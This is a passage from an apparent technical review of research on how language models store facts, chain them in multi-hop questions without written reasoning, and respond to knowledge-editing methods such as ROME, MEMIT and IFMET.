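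Looped models do not always need this help. The one that Zhang and colleagues trained answered most questions about reserved facts without it, but its training data included far more two-hop combinations for each fact. With enough of these examples, a looped model may learn to produce output that it can use as input.

Timing still matters in ordinary models. In Shi's experiments, inserting the model's own state for the right country helped little after the early and middle layers. A successful edit has to meet both conditions.

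Even that may not be enough. The models that scored 99% and 2% in Zhang and Chen's paper were trained to predict only the answer, whereas real language models are trained to predict every token. Zhang and Chen mainly wanted to find out whether models trained on every token learn to combine facts and keep that ability. When they trained the more successful design this way, its accuracy on the unpractised group peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%. It still recalled every individual fact and, in nearly all runs, found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions. Supplying the correct embedding by hand recovered at most 18 percentage points of accuracy. The later failures arose mainly in the second lookup, and Zhang and Chen do not know why, or whether large language models lose the ability in the same way.

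## The view that facts share one geometry

A model represents each entity as a vector, or a position in a space with many dimensions, and it may store facts in the arrangement of those positions. If so, changing Mathews's country would mean moving him in that space, which would also change his relations to other entities, just as moving a town on a map changes its distance from every other town. The hop-by-hop, direct-recall and separate-facts views instead treat his citizenship as a separate item that an editor can replace, even if other facts then need attention too.

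### A lookup table or a map

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, treat a set of facts as a graph, in which each entity is a node and each fact is an edge joining two nodes. They contrast two ways for a model to score how well entity b follows entity a, where e(a) is the vector for a:

associative memory: score(a, b) = e(a)ᵀ W e(b)

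geometric memory: score(a, b) = e(a)ᵀ e(b)

In an associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary labels, nearly at right angles to one another, and the matrix W works as a lookup table of which labels go together. An edit can change one entry and leave the rest alone, which is roughly what ROME is designed to do. A geometric memory has no such table, and the score is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The only way to change the score is to move one of the vectors, which generally changes that entity's scores with other entities too.

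To find out which kind of memory models learn, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on graphs in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. The models learned every edge individually. They were also trained on 75% of the paths to do a harder task, naming the first node on a path given only the last. On the remaining paths, accuracy reached 100% in some graphs. The largest graphs had 50,000 nodes. A model using a lookup table would have to trace up to ten edges back in a single pass, without having been trained on the intermediate steps. The task is much easier with a geometric memory, because nodes on the same path lie close together and the model only has to pick the central node's neighbour that is closest to the given node.

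The same clustering appeared in models trained only on single edges, a task that does not require learning about paths. The models also had enough capacity for a table, since on small graphs the same architectures could fit the edges with their embeddings frozen at random values. A table formed in about two training steps, compared with about 100 for the geometry. The researchers can explain the geometry only partly, and only in a simpler two-layer network, where training favours the broadest patterns in the graph. They suspect that geometric memory makes editing harder, but they did not test this.

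### Moving one entity on a ring

Suppose twelve entities, numbered 1 to 12, are arranged around a circle like the hours on a clock. Eight relations, one to four places in either direction, give 96 facts. A model can compute these facts instead of listing them. To find the entity two places clockwise of 3, it can rotate the position of 3 clockwise by 60 degrees and return the entity there, which is 5.

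An editor now changes one fact, so that the entity one place clockwise of 3 is 7 instead of 4. If the model does this by moving 7 to just after 3 and closing the gap 7 left, the order becomes 1, 2, 3, 7, 4, 5, 6, 8 and so on. All eight facts about 7 change, and so do many facts in which 7 was neither subject nor object. For example, the entity two places clockwise of 3 was 5 and is now 4. Facts that relate 9, 10, 11 and 12 to one another stay the same, because those entities keep their relative positions.

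The number of changed answers depends on how far the new object was from the old one:

| New entity one place clockwise of 3 | Distance from the old answer, 4 | Answers changed, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 30 |
| 6 | 2 | 40 |
| 7 | 3 | 46 |
| 8 | 4 | 48 |

Each edit to a lookup table would change only one answer, but the table would then be inconsistent, since 7 would come directly after both 3 and 6. Consistency therefore requires many of the changes on the ring. They are damage only if the editor wanted the other facts to stay as they were.

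### Representation shattering

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, built a larger version of this ring and edited a model trained on it. They arranged 2,048 entities in three unrelated circular orders, each with the same eight relations as the example, and trained a two-layer transformer on walks through the facts. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts and did equally well on facts it could infer only by reversing a relation. It got 79% to 94% right on questions that combined two relations in a way it had not seen. When the researchers projected its hidden states into three dimensions, the entities formed rings.

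They then used ROME to change single facts in one order. A second order supplied facts for the editor to preserve, and a third, which the editor never used, served as a test. To measure how far an edit disturbed the arrangement, they recorded the distance between every pair of entities before the edit, in a matrix D, and after it, in D*:

R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so R is 0 if every distance stays the same. The table gives the results for the test order, with losses in percentage points.

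| Distance between old and new object | R | Loss on facts seen in training | Loss on reversed facts | Loss on combined facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 21.89 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| 3 | 26.52 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| 4 | 28.68 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 80.6 |

Replacing one fact's object with another two places away destroyed most of the facts the model had learned, including facts with no logical connection to the edit. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Among those edits, the loss of accuracy closely followed how much they distorted the model's representations (r² = 0.905).

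The damage is clear, but the ring does not fully explain it. Moving an entity on one ring should not affect the other two rings, and the model did keep the three orders in separate regions of its space. Yet the edit damaged all three almost equally. The model's small size may be part of the reason. It had vectors of only 24 numbers for 2,048 entities, so the keys that ROME works with must overlap heavily, and an edit to one spreads to many others.

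R also mixes changes of shape with changes of scale. If an edit made every distance 29 times as large, R would be 28 although the ring would be intact. The results for newer editors suggest that the size of R matters less than it seems. With AlphaEdit, R in the test order was nearly the same at distance 2 (6.89) and distance 4 (6.99), but the loss on facts seen in training grew from 48 to 66 points. With MEMIT, R also hardly changed, while the loss grew from 52 to 70 points.

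### From small graphs to large models

Pretrained models contain some similar rings. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the hidden states for the twelve months form a circle at layer 19. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to change the model's answers to questions such as "Which month is eight months after January?" so that they were wrong by one, two or three months. They made 36 edits for each size of error. The larger the error, the more the circle lost its shape and the worse the model did on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Because the number of edits was the same each time, repeated editing alone cannot explain the difference.

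Months are an unusually tidy case, however. The researchers also tested a more ordinary kind of fact by editing GPT-2 XL to place 25 European cities in new countries. They could not find a clear tree of cities and countries in the model's hidden states, but they could measure which countries lay near each other. Moving a city to the farthest available country distorted the arrangement only about 15% more, on average, than moving it to the nearest. This effect is much weaker than in the small model, and they did not report whether the edited model got more facts wrong.

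A ring of facts does not always produce a ring of vectors, either. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small transformers to name the next node in several kinds of graph. The models memorised chains and cycles perfectly, but the distance between two nodes barely correlated with the distance between their vectors (0.04). In irregular networks, where most links are local and a few are long, the correlation was 0.63. They argue that many almost random arrangements of vectors work equally well for a chain or cycle, but fewer do for an irregular graph. Nishi and colleagues had trained their model on neighbours up to four places away, which may have helped produce a ring.

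The disagreement with Noroozizadeh and colleagues may be partly about measurement. They sometimes found a zigzag, in which neighbours were far apart and nodes two steps apart were close together. This arrangement is highly ordered, but a simple comparison of distances could miss it. Adding examples that mapped each node to itself usually removed the zigzag. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this is why teaching a model that an entity is itself helps with two-hop questions.

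Real facts form an irregular network, so large models could well store some of them geometrically. But Reddy and colleagues used models with fewer than 2 million parameters, and they leave open whether their findings hold at larger scales.

### Which facts move together

Other researchers have looked for signs of shared storage in pretrained models without assuming any particular shape. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, asked when an edit spreads to facts that ought to change with it. If Leonardo DiCaprio becomes a citizen of Syria, for example, the benchmark they used expects his language to become Arabic. For each fact, they calculated the gradient, a list of how much the probability of the answer would rise or fall with a small change to each weight. They then compared the gradients of two facts x and y:

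GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y))

A value near 1 means that the same weight changes would make both answers more likely, and a value near 0 means that the two facts depend on the weights in unrelated ways. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, edited with ROME and MEMIT, edits tended to spread better when the value was higher. The correlation was as high as 0.85, depending on the model, the editor and the measure of success.

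The similarity between gradients did not match the logical relations between statements. "DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "DiCaprio is not a citizen of" had very similar gradients, and the edited models completed both with "Syria". The models also often answered "Syria" when asked about his language, and the gradient for that answer was more similar to the edited fact's than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In a bilingual model, the gradients for the same fact in English and Chinese were almost unrelated, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

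Any network in which facts share weights should show a correlation of this kind. If a small step along the gradient of x raises the probability of its answer, it changes the probability of the answer to y in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. This is true whether the model keeps a map or a crowded table. Qin and colleagues describe their result as a correlation, not a cause. They also found no significant relationship for facts that were supposed to stay the same, the facts that matter most to the claim that moving one entity disturbs others.

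Similarity between hidden states predicts that disturbance better than GradSim does. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compared the states for two facts at the last token of each subject, in a single layer of the unedited model. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output changed for the other. Across three models and five editors, the rank correlation between similarity and change ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. The affected facts were often unrelated. In GPT-J, one cluster of 1,149 similar facts covered 397 subjects, and 88% of its close pairs were about different subjects.

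This is the best evidence from pretrained models that edits spread by proximity. The correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes. They also measured how far the outputs moved, not how many answers became wrong. Overlapping keys in a lookup table could produce the same pattern.

Closeness to the edited fact also seems to increase unwanted changes more than it helps wanted ones. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same also changed. Facts that should have changed were updated correctly most often when they were moderately close to the edited one. Damage to facts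 that should have stayed the same rose steadily with closeness and was greatest where many facts were packed together.

### Facts inside an entity's own vector

A geometric memory need not be so fragile. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe one in which an entity's vector contains its own facts. With R relations, the vector for subject s consists of R blocks, one for each answer:

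e(s) = [code of answer 1, code of answer 2, …, code of answer R]

The MLP layer uses the relation in the question to select the matching block, and stores no facts itself. The researchers prove that this works with vectors whose length grows only in proportion to R log N, where N is the number of subjects, because each block needs only enough numbers to distinguish N possible answers.

They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects and found much the same structure, except that the blocks overlapped as a sum of vectors. They then froze a trained model, invented a new set of facts and wrote them into the subject vectors alone. The MLP layer still retrieved many of these facts, although it had not been trained on them. An editor would therefore not find the facts by looking in that layer.

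This result weakens the claim that moving one entity must disturb many facts. When the researchers moved a subject's vector just enough to change one answer, its other answers mostly stayed the same. Facts did interfere with each other when the vectors were too short. With 16 relations and vectors of 48 numbers, the model got 59% of the questions right, and 84% of its errors gave a different property of the right subject. This interference comes from crowding within one entity's vector, whereas on the ring it comes from the entity's position among its neighbours.

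Chained questions are harder for such a memory. To answer every two-hop question directly from the subject's vector, a model with 16 relations would need 256 blocks per subject, and for four hops it would need 65,536. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model answering without written steps needs either much longer vectors or many more weights in its other layers. They construct one alternative that looks up each hop separately, much like the hop-by-hop view, with an MLP layer wide enough to hold every fact. Writing out the steps removes this need, because each time the model writes an entity's name, it can fetch that entity's vector and use only the single-fact blocks.

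The experiments agree with the theory, though the models had only one layer, so they could not have used a separate lookup for each hop. The models were almost perfect on questions with up to four hops and 16 relations when they used written steps, but without those steps, accuracy fell sharply as hops and relations increased.

If Mathews's vector has a block for the capital of his country, that is direct recall in geometric form. To change his citizenship, an editor would have to rewrite the citizenship block and also the blocks for the country's capital, currency, anthem and so on.

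It is unclear how far either design describes large models. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues could often read a subject's properties from its hidden state with a linear formula, most easily in layers 50% to 80% of the way through the model. On facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, the formula's first choice was right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the models rely on it.

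### When the geometry helps an edit

When facts share a structure, editing one can also update the facts that should follow from it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained transformers on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out every fact about who was whose father or mother, although the other relations implied these facts. Some models inferred almost all the missing facts, while others trained on the same data inferred few.

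The researchers compared one model of each kind. In the successful one, a matrix for each relation could predict which entities it joined:

score(s, r, o) = sᵀ Mᵣ o

Reversing a relation corresponded to transposing its matrix, and combining two relations corresponded to multiplying their matrices. When the researchers edited a fact in this model, the reverse fact and other dependent facts changed correctly. In the unsuccessful model, the edit worked but the related facts did not change to match. A geometry that encodes the right relations may thus be an advantage, and the harm in the ring experiments may come from editing methods that do not account for it. However, the two models differ in more than their geometry, and the researchers did not test whether large commercial models have this structure.

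### What this predicts for the Mathews edit

If the hop-by-hop view is right, changing Mathews's citizenship to British should affect only the model's answers to questions that pass through his citizenship, not its answers about a painter or a film star. If facts share one geometry, the edit should also disturb facts about people whose vectors lie near his, even if no chain of facts connects them to him. Baser and colleagues found this pattern.

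The views also differ on how the choice of new country affects the edit. If the model works through the chain, the edit should work with any country that the later layers can recognise. On the geometric view, a country far from the United States in the model's space should cause more damage than a near one, including to facts about other people.

Nishi and colleagues' experiments support this, but they do not rule out a simpler explanation. A more distant object may require ROME to change the weights more, which would do more harm to any memory with overlapping keys. A better test would change Mathews's citizenship to near and distant countries, using weight changes of equal size, and then ask the model about people unconnected to him. If the edits to distant countries still did more damage, an editor would have to protect the arrangement around Mathews as well as the chain that leads from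 him to London.

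## Whether models combine facts they never saw together

If no training text mentioned Eddie Mathews and Washington D.C. together, a model had no text to learn a direct association from. The direct-recall view predicts it will fail to name the capital of Mathews's country, or at best guess it. The hop-by-hop and shared-representation views predict it can still succeed, because it needs only the two separate facts and a way to pass the country from one to the other. The geometric view's prediction is less definite. A map might place Mathews near Washington D.C. because both belong near the United States, even if no text mentioned them together.

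Most correct answers don't show whether a model combined two facts or had seen them together, because a large model is trained on so much text that almost any pair may have appeared somewhere. Researchers have tried choosing real questions whose first subject and answer are unlikely to appear together in the training text, but they can't be certain. They have also tried inventing the facts, which removes the doubt but may give the model a task unlike anything in its training.

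### Real questions without the familiar pairs

In late 2024, researchers tested leading models on real questions after dropping those whose first subject and answer might have appeared together in training. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Plenty of text mentions the actress alongside the United States, so a model could answer correctly without knowing the year. The researchers also dropped questions that a model could guess from part of the wording or from how common the answer was.

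When the best models knew both facts, they answered about 80% of the questions correctly if the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year.

Direct recall can't easily explain the 80% score, and the 5% score shows that these models had no general ability to chain any two facts they knew. One possible reason for the difference is that countries are the subjects of many sentences, about capitals, currencies and leaders, so later layers are often trained to recall facts about a country. Years more often come at the end of a fact. This explanation would fit the shared-representation view, but the scores don't test it.

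### Two invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 chains of three names, such as Russ, whose spouse is Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the individual facts, each in 30 wordings, and kept the two facts of a chain in separate training examples. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn what such a question requires. They then tested the models on two-hop questions from the other 243 chains.

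The models learned the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the new questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. In the two open models, where the researchers could also check probabilities, the right city received about the same probability as a city taken at random from the other test answers.

On the hop-by-hop view, this could happen if fine-tuning had stored the second fact in earlier layers than the first. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the facts had landed in random layers, about half the chains would have been in the right order by luck, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training the first facts into roughly the first twelve layers of Llama and the second facts into the next twelve, then training the whole model on two-hop questions. They went through this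 sequence twice. Accuracy on new questions didn't improve, and the probability of the right answers stayed close to chance. The staged training also weakened the model's recall of the single facts, which partly confounds the test.

Another attempt added a training signal that pushed the layer-10 state at the end of the description towards the bridge entity. Llama learned to produce the bridge entity there for the training questions but not for new ones. The failure that followed is therefore weak evidence of what the model could have done with a bridge entity in the right place.

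### One invented fact and one familiar one

In the abstract of their November 2024 version, Balesni and colleagues wrote that models "completely fail" to combine facts they have learned separately, a failure they named the two-hop curse. In the revised paper, they keep this finding but limit it to pairs in which both facts are invented, because a further experiment gave a different result.

For that experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 sets of about 20 facts, each linking fictional people to something real. In one set, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model who created her favourite language, or when it first appeared. The model could have learned those facts about Scala only in its original training.

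The fine-tuned models knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. If they had combined the facts whenever they knew both, they would have answered about 64% of the two-hop questions correctly. They answered about 20%, and the rate varied widely by type of entity. That score is poor, but it is strong evidence that the model can combine two facts without writing out the steps, since no text had connected this invented person with the creator of Scala.

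The Mathews edit also pairs a new first fact with an old second one, and the bridge entity, the United Kingdom, is one the model already knows well. After ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact, Llama could use that fact as a first step less than a third of the time, so an edited model's low score on chained questions is not necessarily the fault of the editing method.

It's still unclear why one familiar fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failures come from the mismatch of formats that the shared-representation view describes. The same idea could also explain the successes. Hay appears in hardly any facts, whereas Scala has appeared in many sentences, sometimes as the thing described and sometimes as the answer, so the model may already represent it in a form that works for both. The researchers didn't test this explanation. In preliminary runs, they found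 that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the paraphrases did not account for the difference.

Llama also beat chance on two invented facts when both always appeared in the same training document. It may have been learning to recall the answer directly, because learning to predict the rest of a document that has mentioned Russ includes learning to predict "Showing". When the researchers placed similar chains of facts about other people between the two facts, accuracy fell with three chains and reached chance with ten, although the right answers kept a slight advantage in probability. But a model that had only learned which names share a document would also beat a random guess among all the cities, so Llama need not have combined the two facts to get these results.

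The experiment suggests a reason to distrust good scores on real two-hop questions. Even when a subject and an answer have never appeared in the same sentence, they may have appeared on the same page, and Balesni and colleagues think memorised answers account for much, though not all, of models' success on these questions.

### Natural facts chained through numbers

Questions that link two facts through a number are much less likely to have memorised answers. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires a model to recall Nikola Tesla's age at death and then the element with that number. Hardly anyone has a reason to write about those two facts together. Tests in January 2026 used questions of this kind, including some that linked a state's number of seats in Congress to a Nobel Prize winner, and required models to answer immediately. Always giving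 the most common answer would have scored under 5%.

Some models answered more questions correctly when the prompt included filler tokens, here a count from 1 to 300 after the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the filler.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
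| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, managed 9.7% at two hops and 3.9% at three. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

Claude Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the single facts and correctly answered 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its failures without written reasoning. Khandelwal and Pavlick found the same gap in smaller models, which could recall both facts but still fail to combine them. Newer releases don't always narrow this gap, since Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4 without written reasoning.

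In a related test, Opus 4.5 recalled two numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, and gave their correct sum in 86% of cases. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, it succeeded in 7%. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 89% to 36%. The two sets of questions drew on slightly different facts, but the drops are far too large for that difference to explain them. Recalling two facts independently is evidently much easier than using a result to look up another fact.

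These scores call for some caution because the questions came from a small number of templates, and many also required arithmetic, such as adding 1900 to an age to get a year. The scores also depended on which facts the questions used. On a selection of better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so the test supplied the start of its reply and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could have gone undetected, but probably not much, since it would have raised the four-hop scores too.

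Even so, the improvement since 2024 looks real, because most of the bridge entities in these questions are numbers and years, and the best models of 2024 could hardly use years as bridges.

### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens contain no information about Tesla or the elements, so their effect must come from the extra computation they allow. Each one adds another position where the model runs all its layers.

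Filler doesn't give the model more layers, however, and unlike back-patching or written reasoning, it can't return a late bridge entity to the early layers. It may instead let the model attempt several lookups in parallel at different tokens, or spread out information that would otherwise crowd a single hidden state. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as counting, perhaps for a simpler reason. When the model first reads "Tesla", the state at that position can't use the later words of the question. In the second copy, the state at "Tesla" can use the whole of the first. The added text nearly doubled Opus 4's score on two-hop questions, though its effect has little to do with where the weights store the facts.

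### Models from later in 2026

Measurements on newer models mostly cover reasoning in general. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks with written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) blocked. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers expected models' time horizons to pass seven minutes by 2028.

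GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, passed it within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes on mostly the same tests. The estimate is rough because Astra scored near the maximum on many of them, but it made clear gains on tasks that require sequential steps, including multi-hop lookups.

A small set of questions about a single chain tests this more directly. Each question identifies a city whose airport is named after an inventor, then asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The versions differ only in how they identify the city. Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered each version 20 or 50 times without reasoning tokens.

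| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The correct answer is the same every time, but Astra's accuracy falls as descriptions replace names. This would be expected if the model had to work out each description and sometimes failed. This is only one chain, and the samples are so small that the drop from 70% to 62% could be chance, but a stored association between Einstein's birthplace and a chemical element would not easily explain the pattern.

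Astra is a looped transformer. In the controlled splits of Zhang and colleagues, this design let a small model use reserved facts as a second step. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to its greater general intelligence rather than to looping. The scores can't show whether looping caused the improvement, because Astra differs from earlier models in many other ways.

### Small models and facts in the prompt

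In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of filtered web text. The two-hop test put all the facts in a seven-sentence prompt. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then introduced three more, each of whom shared a birth year with someone in the first group. The model then had to give the birth year of one of the second three. A random guess among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

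When the prompt stated a birth year directly, every model could repeat it with at least 99% accuracy. On the two-hop version, the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, while all the other models scored within five points of guessing. If a model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer, a score of 50% means that it worked out about a quarter of the answers. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt.

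If a model can't combine two facts from its prompt, changing its stored facts won't fix the problem. But the test doesn't measure how well a model combines facts in its weights, because the model has to find both facts by attending to earlier sentences. The models had also only been pretrained, without the later training that commercial models receive. Larger models do much better on such tasks. When the prompt contained a table of the facts needed for each hop and repeated the material, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones. Its difficulty with natural facts therefore seems to lie in retrieving them from its weights in the right order, since it can follow a chain well enough when the facts are in the prompt.

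Small models can also learn to combine facts. Transformers with eight layers learned to combine invented facts after enough two-hop examples, and Allen-Zhu reports that models with fewer than 100 million parameters can learn multi-hop lookups from suitable synthetic text. Ordinary web text may contain few examples that teach this skill, in which case a larger model would need fewer of them to learn it. Allen-Zhu recommends including such examples early in pretraining.

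### What a correct answer implies

When a model names the creator of a fictional person's favourite programming language, it must have combined two facts that it learned separately, because it can't be recalling text that mentions both the person and the creator. Behaviour alone can't show how the model combined them, since quite different internal arrangements would give the same answer.

A correct answer does not establish the order of the steps. A model that finds Scala first and a model that brings up several programmers and then picks one could both reply "Martin Odersky". *Layer-Order Inversion* used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and on the longest chains the answer still often became readable before the first bridge entity.

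The model may have combined the facts during training rather than while answering, as Lin and colleagues found in a one-layer model. If a large model did the same for Mathews and Washington D.C., it would pass every test that excludes familiar pairs, but it might still give the old capital after an edit to his citizenship.

A model's success at combining facts in new ways also does not show how many copies of a fact it stores, because ordinary and looped models can both learn to do this.

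Failures are just as hard to interpret. When Llama failed to produce the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the bridge entity may have appeared too late, been in the wrong form, or reached layers with no usable copy of the second fact. Forcing the facts into the right order across the layers didn't help, so their order was probably not the only problem, but the other explanations remain possible.

An edit also tests whether a model can combine facts it never saw together, because no training text gives London as the capital of Mathews's country. If the edited model answers "London", it has connected the new citizenship with the old fact about the capital. If it answers "Moscow", an editor can't tell from the wrong answer whether to write the citizenship into a second set of layers or to write it differently in the first.

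## Whether one fact must be changed in several places

If a model answers chained questions one hop at a time, it may look up the same fact in an early layer for one question and in a later layer for another. An editor might then have to change Mathews's citizenship in more than one layer. Several newer methods do this, and their edited models answer more chained questions correctly. That is a practical reason to edit several layers, but much weaker evidence that the model originally stored the fact in more than one place.

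### Why an edit to one layer can miss

ROME's formula determines which inputs an edit affects. If k is the subject's key and v is the new value, the edited layer's output for any other key k′ is:

Ŵk′ = Wk′ + g(k′)(v − Wk), where g(k′) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

The first term is the old output. The difference v − Wk is the full change intended for the subject, and g is the fraction of that change that the layer adds. This fraction is 1 for the subject's own key and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it. If C were the identity matrix and all keys had the same length, g would be the cosine similarity between k and k′.

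Yao and colleagues use a simpler version to compare editing methods, in which this gate is either open or closed:

output(x) = Wx + G(x)δ(x)

Here δ(x) is the change, and the gate G(x) is 1 if the input x matches the edited subject and 0 otherwise. In ROME, the gate is a by-product of the arithmetic, whereas WISE has a separate mechanism for it.

ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Suppose someone uses it to change Mathews's citizenship and then asks for the capital of his country. When the state at "Mathews" reaches layer 6, its key is close to k, so g is close to 1 and the layer adds the new value. An early edit is in the right place here because citizenship is the first step, and the layers that look up the capital come later and can use the new country.

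When the edited fact is the second step, the edit is not triggered. For example, if an edit changes Spain's capital to Hartford and the question asks for the capital of Picasso's country, the word "Spain" is not in the question, so no token at layer 6 has a key close to the one for Spain. The later layers that look up the capital are unchanged.

Moving the edit to layer 18 would not be enough. ROME would compute the key there at the token "Spain". In the Picasso question, Spain appears in the state at the last token, mixed with the word "capital" and the rest of the question. The two keys could differ so much that g would still be small. An edit to the second step therefore has to match both the layer and the form in which the subject appears there.

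A subject's key varies with the wording even when the question names the subject. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* compares GPT-J's keys for the same subject in an editing prompt and in a rephrasing of it. Their average cosine similarity falls from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Later layers mix in more of the surrounding sentence, so an edit there depends more on the prompt's wording.

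A late edit can also take effect too late when the new fact is the first step in a chain. Yao and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Korean the official language of Japan. After a MEMIT edit to early layers, the new answer rises gradually through the middle and later layers. With WISE, it jumps in rank at layer 29, so the model has almost no layers left in which to use it for anything else.

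### Editing early and late layers

Zhang and colleagues, who reported the Picasso example, looked for the depth at which GPT-J retrieves the second fact. They applied the logit lens to the last token of two-hop questions. The bridge entity was most visible in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. When the question named the bridge entity, that entity had no such peak before the answer.

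The researchers then suppressed the bridge entity in the last token's hidden state, changing the state as little as possible. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 made the final answer less likely, while suppressing an unrelated token had no significant effect. A similar test on the MLP layers pointed to layers 17 to 21, but it is less convincing. As the paper describes it, the researchers altered an MLP layer's output and read the answer's probability from that same output, which doesn't show that the layer used the country to look up the capital.

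Editing experiments support this conclusion more directly. The experiments used PMET, a method closely related to MEMIT, to change layers 3 to 8, then tested the edited model on two sets of about 300 two-hop questions. The model answered 64.3% correctly when the new fact was the first step and 2.9% when it was the second. Before editing, it had given the correct old answers to 50.6% of the first set and 41.7% of the second, so the second set was not much harder.

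The IFMET method edits each fact twice. It first applies PMET to layers 3 to 8 with a prompt such as "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits layers 16 to 20, at the last token, with a two-hop prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The extra fact, that Barcelona is in Spain, comes from Wikidata.

On 3,000 MQuAKE items answered without written reasoning, GPT-J's multi-hop accuracy was 23.0% with IFMET, compared with 11.2% with PMET. For edits towards the end of the chain, IFMET raised accuracy from 6.5% to 33.4% and reduced the share of old answers from 41.9% to 24.3%. Edits in the middle of a chain did not benefit. When Yao and colleagues re-implemented IFMET, it scored 23.2% on Llama-3-8B and 25.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. It beat ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on both models but scored less than half as high as CaKE, which trains all the layers.

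Zhang and colleagues also varied one part of the method at a time. The table gives percentages for a subset of MQuAKE in GPT-J. The last column is the share of facts about similar subjects that stayed the same.

| Edit | Chained questions | Edited facts | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET alone | 15.9 | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| IFMET | 28.4 | 99.6 | 69.9 |
| Late edit only | 23.1 | 66.6 | 62.6 |
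| Both edits, single-fact prompt for the late one | 17.7 | 100.0 | 77.7 |
| Both edits, late one not at the last token | 18.1 | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| Both edits, but both in early layers | 15.1 | 99.6 | 70.3 |

The key calculation predicts this. Editing the later layers with a prompt that names Spain helped little, because the edit stored the new capital under a key that the chained question rarely produces. Editing the early layers with the two-hop prompt didn't help either, because information about the country has not yet reached the last token in those layers. Llama 2 7B showed a similar pattern.

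Depth evidently matters for this kind of edit. When both stages edited early layers, IFMET's second prompt brought no improvement, although it damaged about as many neighbouring facts. This also rules out the simpler explanation that the prompt works just by training the model on the form of the test, which was plausible because the prompt is itself a two-hop question that ends in the new object.

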